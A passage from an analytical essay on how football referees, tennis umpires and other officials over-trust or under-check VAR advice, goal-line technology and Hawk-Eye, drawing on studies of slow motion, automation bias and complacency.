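Removing the factual changes would roughly double the rate of wrong rejection, to about 1.4%, which is still very low. It would probably not change the 73%, because all three wrong changes in 2025/26, including a disallowed Fulham goal, depended on how someone interpreted a foul or a handball. The estimate of k also hardly changes.

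The figure of nine right rejections is less reliable, because a referee can keep his call at the monitor without rejecting any advice. In April 2024 Brighton wanted a penalty at Brentford because Yoane Wissa was holding Lewis Dunk. The referee, Andy Madley, gave nothing, and still gave no penalty after going to the monitor. Howard Webb said on the Premier League's *Match Officials Mic'd Up* that the VAR had already noticed an earlier foul by Dunk on Wissa and had sent Madley to see the whole sequence. Madley had therefore not overruled his VAR, although it looked as though he had.

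Rob Jones's yellow card for David Brooks is hard to classify for a different reason. According to the Premier League (2025), a VAR cannot recommend a yellow card, but a referee at the monitor can make any decision. Jones had originally shown no card, so the yellow matched neither his first decision nor the VAR's suggestion.

The 73% acceptance rate for wrong advice (24 of 33 recommendations) is too low if some of the nine rejections counted as right were actually rejections of right advice. If two were, referees accepted 24 of 31 wrong recommendations, or 77%. If all nine were, they accepted all 24.

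The record is very messy, but one Scottish case is a clear example of a referee rightly rejecting wrong advice. In the 68th minute of Hibernian's match against Aberdeen in February 2025, the referee gave no penalty for a possible handball by a Hibernian player. The VAR recommended a review, and the referee watched the replay and kept his decision. According to the Scottish FA's notes, the panel agreed unanimously that the original call was correct, that the VAR was wrong to recommend a review and that the referee was right to confirm his call. It rated the decision's difficulty 2 out of 5, or "fairly simple".

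Yet the columns beside those notes have a "Y" for a VAR overturn and "Correct" for the VAR's intervention. Anyone who added up the columns would count a right rejection of wrong advice as a right acceptance of right advice. BBC Sport's English totals come without notes for the right rejections, so nobody can check them for the same mistake. BBC Sport does describe the two wrong rejections of 2025/26, but one has a similar inconsistency, because the article classes the VAR's intervention as correct but prints a 4–1 vote against it.

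Even the number of kept calls is uncertain. BBC Sport counted four in 2022/23 and two in each of the next two seasons. Walker and colleagues don't break down their 12 by season, but their regression implies that six or seven came in 2022/23 and only about one in 2024/25. The Sky Sports reports and the panel may be counting different things.

A case from November 2026 can't be placed anywhere in the table, because the panel's verdict alone doesn't show which error the referee made. According to Gulf News' *Premier League refereeing errors reach joint-record high after controversial decisions*, the VAR, Michael Oliver, sent Farai Hallam to the monitor after Hull's Nobel Mendy brought down Arsenal's Kai Havertz in the penalty area. Hallam gave no penalty because Havertz had been offside. The panel decided 5–0 that he should have given one, since Mendy was already holding Havertz before any offside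 offence, and it blamed both officials. Hallam wrongly rejected Oliver's advice if Oliver wanted a penalty, but wrongly accepted it if Oliver pointed out the offside.

### How much weight a panel's vote can bear

In the first two rounds of 2026/27, the panel was unanimous about the on-field decision in 50 of 56 incidents. But most of those were easy, and many were measured offsides or hopeless appeals for handball. The panel thought the referee had got six matters of judgement wrong, and it split on three of them. One was a penalty against Liverpool's goalkeeper, Alisson, which the panel considered incorrect by only 3–2, although all five members agreed that the VAR should not have intervened.

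Because the totals are so small, one panel member's vote can change them noticeably. In 2025/26 the panel identified 10 of the 25 VAR errors by a 3–2 vote: one of the three wrong acceptances, one of the two wrong rejections and 8 of the 20 missed interventions. The wrong acceptance was the decision to disallow Dan Ballard's goal for Sunderland against Nottingham Forest on the VAR's advice. If one member had voted the other way, the season would have had two wrong acceptances instead of three.

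The members discuss each clip before voting, so their votes aren't five independent opinions either. According to the Premier League, they also receive training from the league and Pro Ref, and are expected to consider the league's own football principles as well as the laws of the game. A 5–0 result is therefore good evidence that a decision met the league's expectations, but weaker evidence that it met the laws of the game as a Spanish or Italian referee would read them.

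The panel's work also isn't comparable with the international study that put the accuracy of referees' first decisions at 92.1%. According to the Premier League, the panel's figure for the first 25 rounds of 2024/25 was 86%. Unlike the study, the panel can't leave out disputed incidents, so it is bound to rule that some debatable calls were wrong.

Clubs do not always accept the results. The Premier League's clubs created the panel in 2022 so that the refereeing body would no longer control performance statistics, although that body still has a seat on it. Scotland abandoned its panel in the summer of 2026 because clubs were frustrated with how its members voted, according to Head Topics' *Premier League KMI Panel logs joint-record six on-field errors in one weekend*.

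The most serious difficulty for measuring over-trust is that the panel watches replays, as the VAR does. If every camera made a fair tackle look like a trip, the VAR would recommend a penalty, the referee would agree at the monitor, and the panel would probably approve. The table would then count a wrong acceptance as a right one. A few such errors would matter, because the table has 415 right acceptances and only 33 wrong recommendations. If 8 of the 415, or about 2%, were mistakes shared by the VAR, the referee and the panel, referees would have accepted 32 of 41 wrong recommendations, or 78%.

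## Why referees accept wrong advice

On 30 August 2025, Josh King scored for Fulham in the 22nd minute at Chelsea, and the referee, Rob Jones, gave the goal. The VAR, Michael Salisbury, went back to an incident near the halfway line, where King's teammate Rodrigo Muniz had trodden on the foot of Chelsea's Trevoh Chalobah while turning with the ball. Salisbury sent Jones to the monitor, and Jones disallowed the goal. Chelsea went on to win 2–0.

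The BBC's *Fulham and Wolves wronged by VAR* reports that the KMI panel unanimously supported Jones's first decision. The panel thought Salisbury was wrong to intervene and Jones was wrong to change his call.

Jones had declined to send off David Brooks that January, despite the VAR's recommendation. 90min's *Premier League VAR history made in Chelsea's draw with Bournemouth* (2025) notes that no Premier League referee had previously failed to follow a red-card recommendation. So timidity is a poor explanation for what happened at Chelsea, and it makes more sense to look at what Jones heard and saw.

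### What Jones heard and saw

Sky Sports' *PGMOL acknowledges VAR was wrong to intervene for Fulham's disallowed goal* reports that Salisbury, the VAR, told Jones, the referee, to review Muniz's contact with Chalobah. Jones may not have heard much of the discussion behind this advice, since the Premier League says officials on the pitch do not hear every conversation in the video room. A referee who misses that discussion can't easily tell whether the VAR was sure at once or changed his mind before deciding.

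After watching the replay, Jones announced that Muniz "commits a careless challenge, stands on the foot of the Chelsea defender", according to the BBC's *'How you disallow that is unbelievable'*. Nobody disputed that Muniz's boot came down on Chalobah's foot. Whether he had been careless was a judgement that footage of the boot landing couldn't settle.

Howard Webb thought the officials had missed how the contact came about. In TNT Sports' *Disallowing Fulham's opening goal at Chelsea was 'wrong' decision*, he explains that Muniz had the ball, turned naturally and put his foot down in a space Chalobah had just moved his own foot into. He says in the BBC's *Disallowing King goal was 'misjudgement'* that the officials had become "super focused" on the contact.

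A referee at the monitor may accept wrong advice because the replay matches what a colleague described. If the colleague says that a player stood on an opponent's foot, and the screen shows a boot on a foot, the colleague appears to be right. But the screen would show the same thing if the contact had been an accident that nobody should punish.

The panel's 5–0 vote needs a little caution because its members may have known what Webb thought. He called Fulham on the day of the match and publicly said the decision was wrong before the panel's verdict appeared. Better evidence comes from Mike Dean, a former Premier League referee who was commenting on the match for Sky Sports that afternoon. He said it was not a foul, and that Jones had been "sucked in by the VAR". Chelsea's manager, Enzo Maresca, thought it was clearly a foul, but he may have been biased because his team had just won.

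### An invitation with an opinion in it

A VAR has usually reached a conclusion by the time he recommends a review. After Simon Hooper gave Liverpool a penalty against Wolves, the VAR decided that Diogo Jota had left his leg out to create the contact. He then sent Hooper to the monitor, and Hooper withdrew the penalty. The Premier League reports that Webb approved of the change.

Hooper's case shows why a referee should take the invitation seriously, but the invitation becomes a problem if it also changes what he thinks he can see.

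Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron (2006) found this kind of influence among fingerprint examiners, in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*. They gave each of five experts a pair of prints that that expert had declared a match years earlier. They told the experts that the pair came from a notorious mistaken identification, and asked them to judge from the prints alone. Three now said that the prints did not match, one could not decide, and one kept to his earlier conclusion. Five people are a very small sample, but the prints had not changed, so better pictures can't explain the new answers.

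A referee who is influenced in this way counts the VAR's opinion twice, once as advice and again as part of what he believes he saw for himself. In the earlier illustration, a recommendation from a good VAR meant an 87% chance that the call was wrong. Suppose the replay gives no evidence either way, but the recommendation leads the referee to judge the footage twice as likely if his call was wrong as if it was right. He would then put the chance that he was wrong at 93%, which is enough to change the call even under a rule that demanded 90% certainty.

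### Choosing the clips

The VAR decides which angle the referee sees first and has good reason to choose the one that shows the contact most clearly. That choice can mislead the referee even if the VAR is honest and careful.

Suppose a fair challenge looks like a foul from any one camera 10% of the time, and a real foul looks like one 60% of the time. If the referee sees one angle chosen at random, it is six times as likely to look like a foul when there was one as when there wasn't.

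Suppose the VAR searches eight angles and shows the referee the one that looks most like a foul. If the angles were independent, at least one would look like a foul for 57% of fair challenges and for nearly every real foul. That image would then be only about 1.8 times as probable after a real foul as after a fair challenge. Real cameras overlap, so the search would weaken the evidence less than this, but the referee should still discount a damning angle if he knows that someone went looking for it. He could recover some of the lost information by asking whether the other angles also show a foul.

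The VAR also decides where a clip begins. A clip that starts with Muniz's boot in the air shows him landing on Chalobah. One that starts two seconds earlier also shows Muniz turning and Chalobah moving his foot, which Webb thought made the contact innocent.

West Ham's Fabian Balbuena may have suffered from a similar problem. After he cleared the ball, his boot caught Chelsea's Ben Chilwell on the follow-through. The VAR recommended a review and the referee showed a red card, but West Ham had it overturned on appeal, according to the Premier League's *VAR explained*. As with Muniz, the contact was real and the argument was about the movement that led to it. A successful appeal doesn't prove that the referee was wrong, though, as the dispute over Leny Yoro's red card shows.

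### Slow motion

Slow motion is the best-known suspected cause, but the evidence that it misleads referees is weaker than its reputation suggests. Slowing down a tackle may make the player appear to have had time to think about it. In an American study by Caruso, Burns and Converse (2016), *Slow motion increases perceived intent*, people watched footage of a shooting during an attempted robbery. The odds of a unanimous verdict of first-degree murder were about four times as high among simulated juries who saw only the slowed footage. Those viewers were lay people, so researchers in Belgium ran a similar study with referees.

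Spitz, Moors and colleagues (2018), in *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials*, showed 60 tackles from international matches to 88 elite referees from five European countries. Each referee saw each tackle once, half of them at normal speed and half at quarter speed. Two former international referees had decided the right punishment for each tackle beforehand, and UEFA's refereeing chief had settled their disagreements.

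The referees agreed with the experts 63% of the time in slow motion and 61% at normal speed, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But the odds of a more severe punishment were about 2.5 times as high in slow motion, with a 95% range of roughly 1.6 to 3.7.

It might seem odd that referees could become so much harsher without becoming less accurate. The model that Spitz and colleagues fitted to their data explains how, if we use its estimates to work out what an average referee would do with an average tackle of each type:

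| Experts' verdict | Speed | No card | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow card | Normal | 13% | 81% | 6% |
| Yellow card | Slow | 6% | 81% | 13% |
| Red card | Normal | 1% | 58% | 41% |
| Red card | Slow | under 1% | 37% | 63% |

For yellow-card tackles, slow motion led referees to make fewer mistakes that were too lenient and more that were too harsh, and the share of correct answers stayed the same. For red-card tackles, it made them more likely to be right. In signal detection terms, slow motion lowered the referees' threshold for a severe punishment without clearly improving their ability to tell tackles apart.

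The doubling from 6% to 13% matters most when a VAR asks a referee to consider turning a yellow card into a red. Walsh's *PGMOL release VAR audio of Malo Gusto red card decision* describes one such case from September 2023, in which Jarred Gillett booked Chelsea's Malo Gusto for a high tackle, then changed the card to red after a visit to the monitor. A referee who saw only the slowed replay in such a case would be more likely to send off a player who didn't deserve it.

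Two years later, an English experiment did not find the same bias. Mather and Breivik (2020), in *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video*, tested 80 of the 100 officials in the top two English divisions (31 referees and 49 assistants). The 60 incidents they judged came from foreign leagues, so that the officials wouldn't recognise them. Each official watched two six-second clips of an incident, both at normal speed, both at quarter speed or one of each, and then said how heavy the contact was, whether it was deliberate and what the punishment should be.

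Officials who saw only slow motion called 53.8% of the contacts deliberate, compared with 56.3% for normal speed. The difference is in the opposite direction from the American result and could easily be chance. The reported test implies a 95% range from about 7 percentage points lower in slow motion to 2 points higher, so a large increase in perceived intent is unlikely, at least for these officials.

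Slow motion did have some effect. It made officials judge yellow-card incidents less severely and red-card incidents more severely, so Mather and Breivik suggest that it may help officials to distinguish the two, and that IFAB could relax its restrictions. But the slowed clips also tended to make ordinary fouls look worse, which would make them harder to tell from yellow-card offences. And when a panel of senior referees later judged the same incidents, the officials agreed with it 55.4% of the time in slow motion and 55.0% at normal speed. If slow motion had sharpened their judgement much, we would expect a bigger improvement than that. (Breivik also worked for Professional Game Match Officials Limited, or PGMOL, the body then in charge of English refereeing, which had an interest in the answer.)

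The Belgian researchers showed the same three seconds of play at both speeds, stretching it to twelve seconds in slow motion. In the English experiment every clip lasted six seconds, so the slow version covered only a second and a half of play and left out much of the build-up. If losing the build-up makes contact look worse, as it may have done with Muniz, contact should have looked especially bad in the English slow-motion clips. That makes it harder to dismiss the English result as a product of the editing.

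Slow motion can make elite officials harsher about some tackles, but not reliably. This effect is also a weak explanation for King's goal, because Jones had to decide whether there was a foul at all. Neither experiment tested that well, since almost all of the Belgian tackles and all of the English ones were fouls. Spitz and colleagues report that in their earlier experiment with staged incidents, slow motion made referees more accurate about whether there was a foul, especially at corners. Slow motion probably helps most in a crowded penalty area, like the one in the West Ham match.

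At a real monitor, the referee can also ask to see the replay at both speeds, which reduced the bias in the American study. In the English experiment, the order of the clips hardly mattered, except that contact looked heavier when the slow one came first.

### Graphics that look exact

Measurements can mislead in a different way, because a clean graphic doesn't show how uncertain they are. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans (2008) made this complaint about tennis in *You cannot be serious!* Hawk-Eye, the ball-tracking system, uses several cameras to estimate the ball's path and then draws the estimated landing spot. Viewers can easily mistake the drawing for a recording. Collins and Evans wanted broadcasters to show the margin of error too.

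The average error reported for the system at that time was 3.6 millimetres. If the errors were normally distributed, their standard deviation would have been about 4.5 millimetres. If the graphic showed a ball touching the line by one millimetre, and nothing else was known about it, the chance that the ball was in would have been only about 59%. At ten millimetres the chance would have been about 99%, but the graphic would have looked equally certain in both cases.

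Offside has a similar problem, since someone or something must identify the moment when a player kicked the ball. The footage Hawk-Eye supplied for Mather and Breivik's experiment ran at 50 frames per second. A player running at eight metres per second covers 16 centimetres between frames, so choosing the wrong frame could easily change a close decision. Faster cameras reduce this error, and the Premier League's thicker lines allow for some of it.

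The referee can't do much about measurement errors, because he usually hears only "offside" or "onside", without a margin. Preventing him from accepting a wrong measurement is up to whoever decides how close a call must be for the on-field decision to stand.

A referee has more to contribute when a decision involves both a measurement and a judgement. Leicester's Wout Faes scored against Fulham while Jamie Vardy was standing in an offside position, and the assistant referee disallowed the goal. According to the Premier League, the VARs agreed that Vardy was offside but thought he hadn't affected the goalkeeper, so they recommended a review. A line across the pitch could show to the centimetre whether Vardy was offside, but it wouldn't help decide whether he had affected the goalkeeper. A referee who let the line's precision settle both questions would be trusting the technology on something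 it hadn't measured.

### Automation bias

Psychologists call the general tendency automation bias. A person relies on an automated cue instead of searching for evidence and weighing it himself. He may not look at other evidence, or he may give it too little weight.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) describes the classic experiment. Eighty students did a simulated flying task, following a target while watching a set of gauges. Half also had a computer that alerted them to events and told them how to respond. The researchers explained that the computer was very reliable but not perfect, while the gauges were always right.

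The computer sometimes gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, and students followed about 65% of these wrong instructions. (They also missed 41% of the events that the computer failed to mention, compared with 3% for students who had only the gauges, but failing to notice something is a separate problem.)

This experiment is better evidence of bias than anything from football, because following the computer could not be a sensible gamble when more reliable gauges were on the same screen. But the participants were students doing several things at once, with little reason to care about an imaginary aircraft, while a referee at the monitor has only one thing to do and cares a great deal about it.

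A 2025 trial with doctors comes closer to professional conditions. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, along with advice from a chatbot. All of them had taken a course on using AI. Half received sound advice on every case, and the other half received advice with errors planted in three of the six. The average diagnostic score was 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second.

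That gap reflects more than bias, because both groups had a chatbot. On those three cases, the physicians with flawed advice received bad advice and also lost the good advice that the other group had. A third group with no advice would have shown how much harm the errors did by themselves. Still, the result suggests that professional training and a course on the technology are not enough to make people immune to wrong advice.

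These findings don't apply directly to Jones, because his advice came from a colleague and he did look at the evidence. Since he didn't skip the check, he would have to have given too little weight to Muniz's turn when he watched the replay, either because he was concentrating on the foot or because he assumed that Salisbury had already considered the rest. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) later attributed wrong actions to a similar mixture of causes in *Accountability and automation bias*. Their participants failed to take in some of the contrary information, and they also believed that the computer's judgement was better than their own.

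### Sharing the blame

Many supporters think referees accept wrong advice because they are afraid. One of them, Neil, asked the BBC why referees always side with the VAR, and thought they seemed too scared to stand up for what they had seen in real time.

A referee who accepts wrong advice shares the mistake with the video assistant referee (VAR), but one who rejects correct advice makes the mistake alone, after a second look, with the replay on every television. He might therefore reasonably change a call that he privately thinks was correct. In that case he doesn't over-trust the VAR, and teaching him that VARs make mistakes would not help.

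PGMOL's response to the Fulham match fits the argument. It removed Salisbury from his next match, Liverpool against Arsenal the following day. Sky Sports, the BBC and TNT Sports all reported his removal, and none reported any punishment for Jones. But PGMOL may instead have treated them differently because Jones had originally got the decision right, and there would have been no mistake without Salisbury's intervention.

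The VAR can share the blame too. Dean thought that Salisbury had "panicked" and lacked the nerve to let the goal stand. A worried VAR can tell himself that he is only asking the referee to have a look and that the referee will decide, while the referee can tell himself that the VAR wouldn't have called him over without being sure. Each may then rely on a check that the other didn't make.

The laboratory evidence doesn't support a simple link between fear of blame and deference. In a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, participants who were told they would have to answer for the accuracy of their decisions or for their overall performance made fewer automation errors than those who were not accountable. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock (1999), reviewing research of this kind in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, concluded that people tend to shift towards their audience's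 views when they know them, and are more likely to examine their own reasoning when they don't.

A referee answers to the VAR, the crowd and the panel. He knows what the VAR thinks and can usually guess what the crowd wants, but he doesn't know how the panel will vote. So fear of their judgment could make him defer or check more carefully.

Israel's referees are also a problem for the blame explanation. At least one expected harsh treatment for sticking with a wrong call after going to the monitor, yet as a group they rejected most of the wrong advice they received.

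### Telling bias from good sense

A referee could object that this psychology is unnecessary because the VAR's advice is usually right. Webb's policy strengthens the objection. He told the BBC that VARs intervened less in the Premier League than in any other major European league, and that he wanted to keep it that way. If VARs speak up only when they are very sure, each recommendation deserves more trust. The few bad ones then become harder to catch, because referees have the same reason to trust them as the good ones. The mistake over King's goal may have been one of the occasional errors to expect from a policy that was working.

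But a referee should still weigh the replay, even if the advice is usually right. At the panel's figure of 93%, the odds are nearly 13 to 1 that a recommendation is right. If wrongly disallowing a goal is nine times as bad as wrongly allowing one, a referee needs odds of at least 9 to 1 to disallow it. Jones should then have let the goal stand if the replay favoured it by only about 1.4 to 1, and the panel, Webb and Dean all thought that the replay clearly favoured it. If Jones thought the two mistakes were equally bad, the replay would have had to favour the goal by nearly 13 to 1, and his decision is easier to defend. Outsiders can't tell which he believed, though Webb says that his guidance is to disallow goals only when the evidence is very clear.

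We can't tell from the Premier League's totals whether referees accept advice because they over-trust it, because they fear blame or because accepting it is sensible. An experiment could separate these explanations by showing referees the same footage and changing only the recommendation.

Researchers could take incidents from foreign leagues, as Mather and Breivik did, and tell half of the referees, chosen at random, that a VAR had recommended a review and how often that VAR was right. Every referee would rate how heavy the contact was and then make a decision, some in private and others knowing that colleagues would see it.

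If the VAR's recommendation made referees rate the same contact as heavier, it would have changed how they saw the pictures, and they would be counting the VAR's opinion twice. If their ratings stayed the same but they changed more calls, they would be treating the recommendation as advice, and we could use the VAR's stated accuracy to judge whether they gave the advice too much weight. If they deferred more when colleagues were watching than when they decided in private, fear of blame would be the better explanation.

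## Relying on a system that has not spoken

When a VAR says nothing about a call, the referee usually assumes the call was right. This is usually safe. In the illustrative 1,000 calls used earlier, fewer than 2% of those the VAR let pass were wrong. But VARs stay silent far more often than they advise, so a small error rate adds up. In the four seasons in which Premier League referees accepted 24 wrong recommendations, the KMI panel found 85 cases where the VAR should have intervened and didn't.

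Those 85 cases aren't all examples of over-trust, because a referee can make a mistake that the VAR also misses without relying on anybody. He relies on the VAR's silence only if it changes what he does. He might drop a doubt because nobody has spoken in his ear, or watch less carefully because he expects someone to correct him.

### A goal without a signal

On 17 June 2020 Aston Villa met Sheffield United as the Premier League returned from its pandemic break. Just before half-time, Oliver Norwood's free kick dropped towards the far post. Villa's goalkeeper, Orjan Nyland, caught it, collided with his teammate Keinan Davis and fell over his own goal line still holding the ball, according to NBC Sports' *Statement on Aston Villa v Sheffield United Goal Decision System error*. The Sheffield United players protested, but the referee, Michael Oliver, pointed to his watch, which had not signalled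 a goal, and play continued. The match finished 0–0.

Hawk-Eye, which runs the goal-line technology, apologised the same day. It explained that Nyland, Davis and the post had hidden too much of the ball from all seven cameras trained on the goal (Guernsey Press, 2020). The equipment had passed its test before kick-off, and the Premier League records the company's statement that it kept working throughout the match.

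A referee's watch does nothing both when the ball stays out and when the cameras can't see it, so Oliver couldn't tell from the watch which had happened. The players who blocked the view of seven cameras may well have blocked his too. Goal-line technology is advisory, so the rules would have let him give the goal without a signal, but only if he or an assistant had seen the ball cross the line.

The VAR had a much better chance to catch the error. TNT Sports' *Goal-line technology fail! Hawk-Eye apologise after stunning incident denies Sheffield United* (2020) reports that replays clearly showed the ball over the line, and Sky Sports' *Sheffield United ghost goal* points out that the laws allowed him to review the incident. PGMOL said in a statement, printed in Trusted Reviews' *Hawk-Eye sorry for epic goal-line tech fail in Premier League return*, that he didn't intervene because the officials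 on the pitch had received no signal and because the situation was unique. The first reason is odd, since the missing signal was what needed checking. The VAR should have been a second check on the goal, but he and Oliver both relied on the lack of a signal.

How much an official should rely on the system's silence depends on how often it misses goals in the conditions at hand. Suppose he would have been 90% sure, without any technology, that the ball had crossed the line. If the system misses one goal in 1,000 and never signals a goal by mistake, its silence should cut his confidence to about 1%. But if it misses half of all goals when a pile of players blocks the cameras, its silence in that situation should leave him 82% sure. An official who knows only that the system almost never fails will make the first calculation even when the cameras are blocked.

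Hawk-Eye said that it had never before seen this level of obstruction in more than 9,000 matches. That figure is weak evidence of how often the system misses a goal when a goalkeeper falls over the line with the ball in his arms, because most matches don't include that situation.

### A system that was switched off

At Wimbledon on 6 July 2025, Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova was a point away from leading Sonay Kartal 5–4 in the first set when Kartal hit a ball long. Because of human error, the electronic system that had replaced the line judges made no call. The umpire, Nico Helwerth, stopped the point and telephoned the officials in charge of the system. He then announced that the system had not tracked the ball and that the players would replay the point. Kartal won the replayed point and went on to win the game, but Pavlyuchenkova won the match.

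The All England Club, which runs the tournament, later explained that the operators had mistakenly switched off the tracking on part of one side of the court. It stayed off for one game, during which three balls needed a call. Helwerth made two of those calls himself, although nobody had told him that the system was off.

Under the rules, if the system fails to make a call, the umpire makes it, and the players replay the point only if he couldn't tell where the ball landed. Pavlyuchenkova said that Helwerth told her after the match that he had also seen the ball out. If so, the rules allowed him to give her the point, but he had the players replay it.

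Oliver treated the system's silence as confirmation, whereas Helwerth was suspicious enough to stop play. But after learning that the system had made no call, he seems to have given his own view no weight. One reason may be that Wimbledon's umpires no longer make a first call on most balls. A football referee must decide before any VAR review, so his decision still stands if the technology fails. Helwerth had not expected to judge the ball, and had to do so after the event in front of a full Centre Court.

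### "Check complete"

A short message can be as ambiguous as silence. In September 2023 Liverpool's Luis Díaz put the ball in the net at Tottenham at 0–0, and the assistant referee flagged him offside. The VAR, Darren England, checked the footage and correctly found that Díaz was onside. But he had lost track of the officials' original decision to disallow the goal, as the Premier League's *Match Officials Mic'd Up Pt 2* explains.

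England said "Check complete", meaning that the goal stood. The referee had disallowed the goal, so he took the words to mean that the offside decision stood, and Tottenham restarted play with a free kick.

The referee had a sensible level of trust in the message from England, the VAR, which he had no reason to think he'd misunderstood. He couldn't measure an offside from the pitch, his assistant had raised a flag, and the message agreed with it. The rules let him change the decision if the VAR gave him a reason, but England didn't give him one.

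RNZ's *VAR officials found to have "lapse of concentration"* (2023) reports that England spoke without first discussing the decision with his assistant VAR, Dan Cook. Webb thought about 20 seconds had passed when the officials realised what had happened. They considered stopping the match, but the laws did not allow them to go back after the restart. For the same reason, a referee can't always treat silence as provisional and wait for a possible correction.

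Webb then asked referees to state their decision clearly and VARs to repeat it back. He also wanted a VAR to finish with a fuller message, such as "Check complete. Offside confirmed." The extra words give the referee something to disagree with. If England had said "goal confirmed", the referee would have known at once that one of them was mistaken.

### Complacency

Psychologists call it "complacency" when people fail to watch a machine closely enough because it usually works. It differs from the automation bias that makes people follow bad advice, since a complacent person may never look at the evidence that would have shown the problem.

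Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) ran the best-known experiment on this kind of reliance, in *Performance consequences of automation-induced "complacency"*. Volunteers in a simple flight simulation had to keep a target centred, manage the fuel and watch a set of gauges. An automated system was supposed to detect and fix faults on the gauges, and the volunteers had to step in when it missed one. The system's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers, while for others the system switched every ten minutes between catching about seven faults in eight and catching just over half.

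The volunteers whose system had constant reliability noticed only about a third of its failures, while those whose system's reliability kept changing noticed about four-fifths. In a second experiment, volunteers who only had to watch the gauges caught nearly all the failures, whether or not the system's reliability changed.

So people missed failures when the machine behaved consistently and they had other work to do. That describes a referee with goal-line technology very well, because the technology had never failed him and he had 22 players to watch. It describes the VAR at Villa Park less well, because checking incidents was his whole job. Judging by PGMOL's explanation, he seems to have decided not to act, which is a different problem from failing to look.

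*Attention and complacency* (Moray and Inagaki, 2000) argues that an operator can miss a rare failure without being complacent. If a gauge almost never fails, a sensible operator will look at it only occasionally and spend his time on things that go wrong more often. He will then miss some failures, even if he divides his attention perfectly. To show that he was complacent, a researcher has to show that he looked less often than the gauge's reliability justified. By this standard, Oliver's glance at his watch is not good evidence of complacency, because he had little reason to expect the first failure of its kind.

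### Whether a safety net makes officials careless

Expecting a correction might also affect the first call. If an official thinks someone will catch his mistakes, he has less reason to avoid making them. But a public correction is embarrassing, so he might try harder. We can't tell by argument alone which effect is stronger.

Tennis is a good test because Hawk-Eye recorded where balls landed at some tournaments before players could use it to challenge calls. From 2006, players at some tournaments could challenge two or three calls per set, and they kept the challenge if they were right. The system's ruling was final, so umpires had no advice to accept or reject, and any over-trust would have to show up in their original calls.

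*AI Oversight and Human Mistakes* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compares those first calls with and without review. The November 2026 version uses 698 men's singles matches, 109 without review and 589 with it. Hawk-Eye's records don't include the calls, so the researchers inferred them from what happened next. For example, if a ball landed out but the player who hit it won the point, the officials must have treated it as in. The researchers also used records of successful challenges to recover the original calls. They couldn't separate the line judges' calls from the umpire's, so the results describe the whole crew.

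Among balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, the share that officials wrongly called in rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. Among those that landed up to 20 mm inside it, the share wrongly called out fell by 4.1 points. Neither change is statistically significant by itself under the paper's most cautious test. The evidence for a real shift comes from comparing the two sides of the line. The error rate just outside it rose by 14.5 points relative to the error rate in the first 40 mm inside it, and chance would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time.

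These officials seem to have raised their threshold for calling a ball out. With review available, their initial call was "in" for 49% of balls within 20 mm of the line, compared with 43% without review. Carelessness would have led to more mistakes on both sides of the line.

Overall accuracy didn't get worse. The mistake rate on balls within 100 mm of the line was 1.1 percentage points lower with review, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The margin of error allows for an increase of at most about half a point, so a large loss of care is unlikely. The one worrying exception is serves that landed within 20 mm of the line, where officials got about 32% wrong without review and about 39% with it. But they made fewer mistakes with review on serves that landed a little further away, which is evidence against the idea that they had stopped paying attention to serves.

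Review was also a much weaker safeguard than people might assume, because it could correct a mistake only if a player noticed and challenged it. The paper's unadjusted figures show how many mistakes went uncorrected per 100 balls within 100 mm of the line.

| Type of mistake | First calls without review | First calls with review | Corrected after a challenge | Left standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
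| Out ball called in | 5.61 | 6.19 | 2.09 | 4.10 |
| In ball called out | 8.28 | 6.27 | 1.35 | 4.92 |

Challenges corrected only about 28% of the mistakes that officials made under review. Hawk-Eye was extremely accurate at locating the ball, but the chance that the whole process would correct an umpire's mistake was far lower. An umpire who relaxed because the cameras were accurate would have overestimated that chance.

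### Why umpires called more balls in

The rules made one kind of mistake more awkward to correct than the other. If an umpire wrongly calls a ball in, the rally continues, and a player who successfully challenges the call wins the point. If the umpire wrongly calls a ball out, the rally stops and can't be resumed, even if Hawk-Eye shows that the ball was in. The umpire then has to decide whether to replay the point or award it to the challenger, and either decision will probably anger one of the players.

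An umpire who wanted to avoid that argument would call more close balls in. Almog and colleagues asked a leading official from the time whether anyone had told umpires to do this, and he said no.

Umpires' behaviour during matches also supports the explanation. After a challenge reversed an "out" call, they became more likely to call later close balls in. After a challenge reversed an "in" call, they moved the other way, but less. The difference was about 8.9 percentage points for each additional reversal. Reversing an "out" call moved later calls towards "in" by 11.5 points more than upholding one did, so the umpires weren't just reacting to being challenged.

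The shift may have a less cynical explanation. Without review, umpires wrongly called balls out much more often than they wrongly called them in, perhaps because, as research on vision suggests, people tend to misjudge where a fast-moving ball bounced. With review, the two kinds of mistake became almost equally common. Umpires may have moved towards a more balanced threshold because they wanted to avoid arguments, or they may have learned from the reversals that they were calling too many balls out.

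The comparison between tournaments also has weaknesses. The researchers had only seven tournaments without review, and nearly all of them took place before the ones with it. When they used only events they could observe both with and without review, the contrast between the two sides of the line fell from 14.5 to 10.2 points and was no longer statistically significant.

The January 2024 version of this research made stronger claims. It reported that umpires had lowered their overall mistake rate by 8%. This is the same 1.1-point fall, but the revised version allows for possible similarities between matches at the same tournament and treats the fall as inconclusive. The earlier version also used a model of attention to estimate that review made umpires care twice as much about wrongly calling a ball out. The revision relies on the observed calls to support the shift and focuses on what it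 means for the value of a review system.

### Baseball's challenges and its new strike zone

Major League Baseball introduced a similar arrangement in 2026. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire behind him calls the pitch a strike if he judges that it passed through the strike zone, an imaginary area over home plate, and a ball otherwise. The batter, pitcher or catcher can immediately challenge the call, and a tracking system then gives a binding ruling. Each team starts with two challenges and keeps any that succeed.

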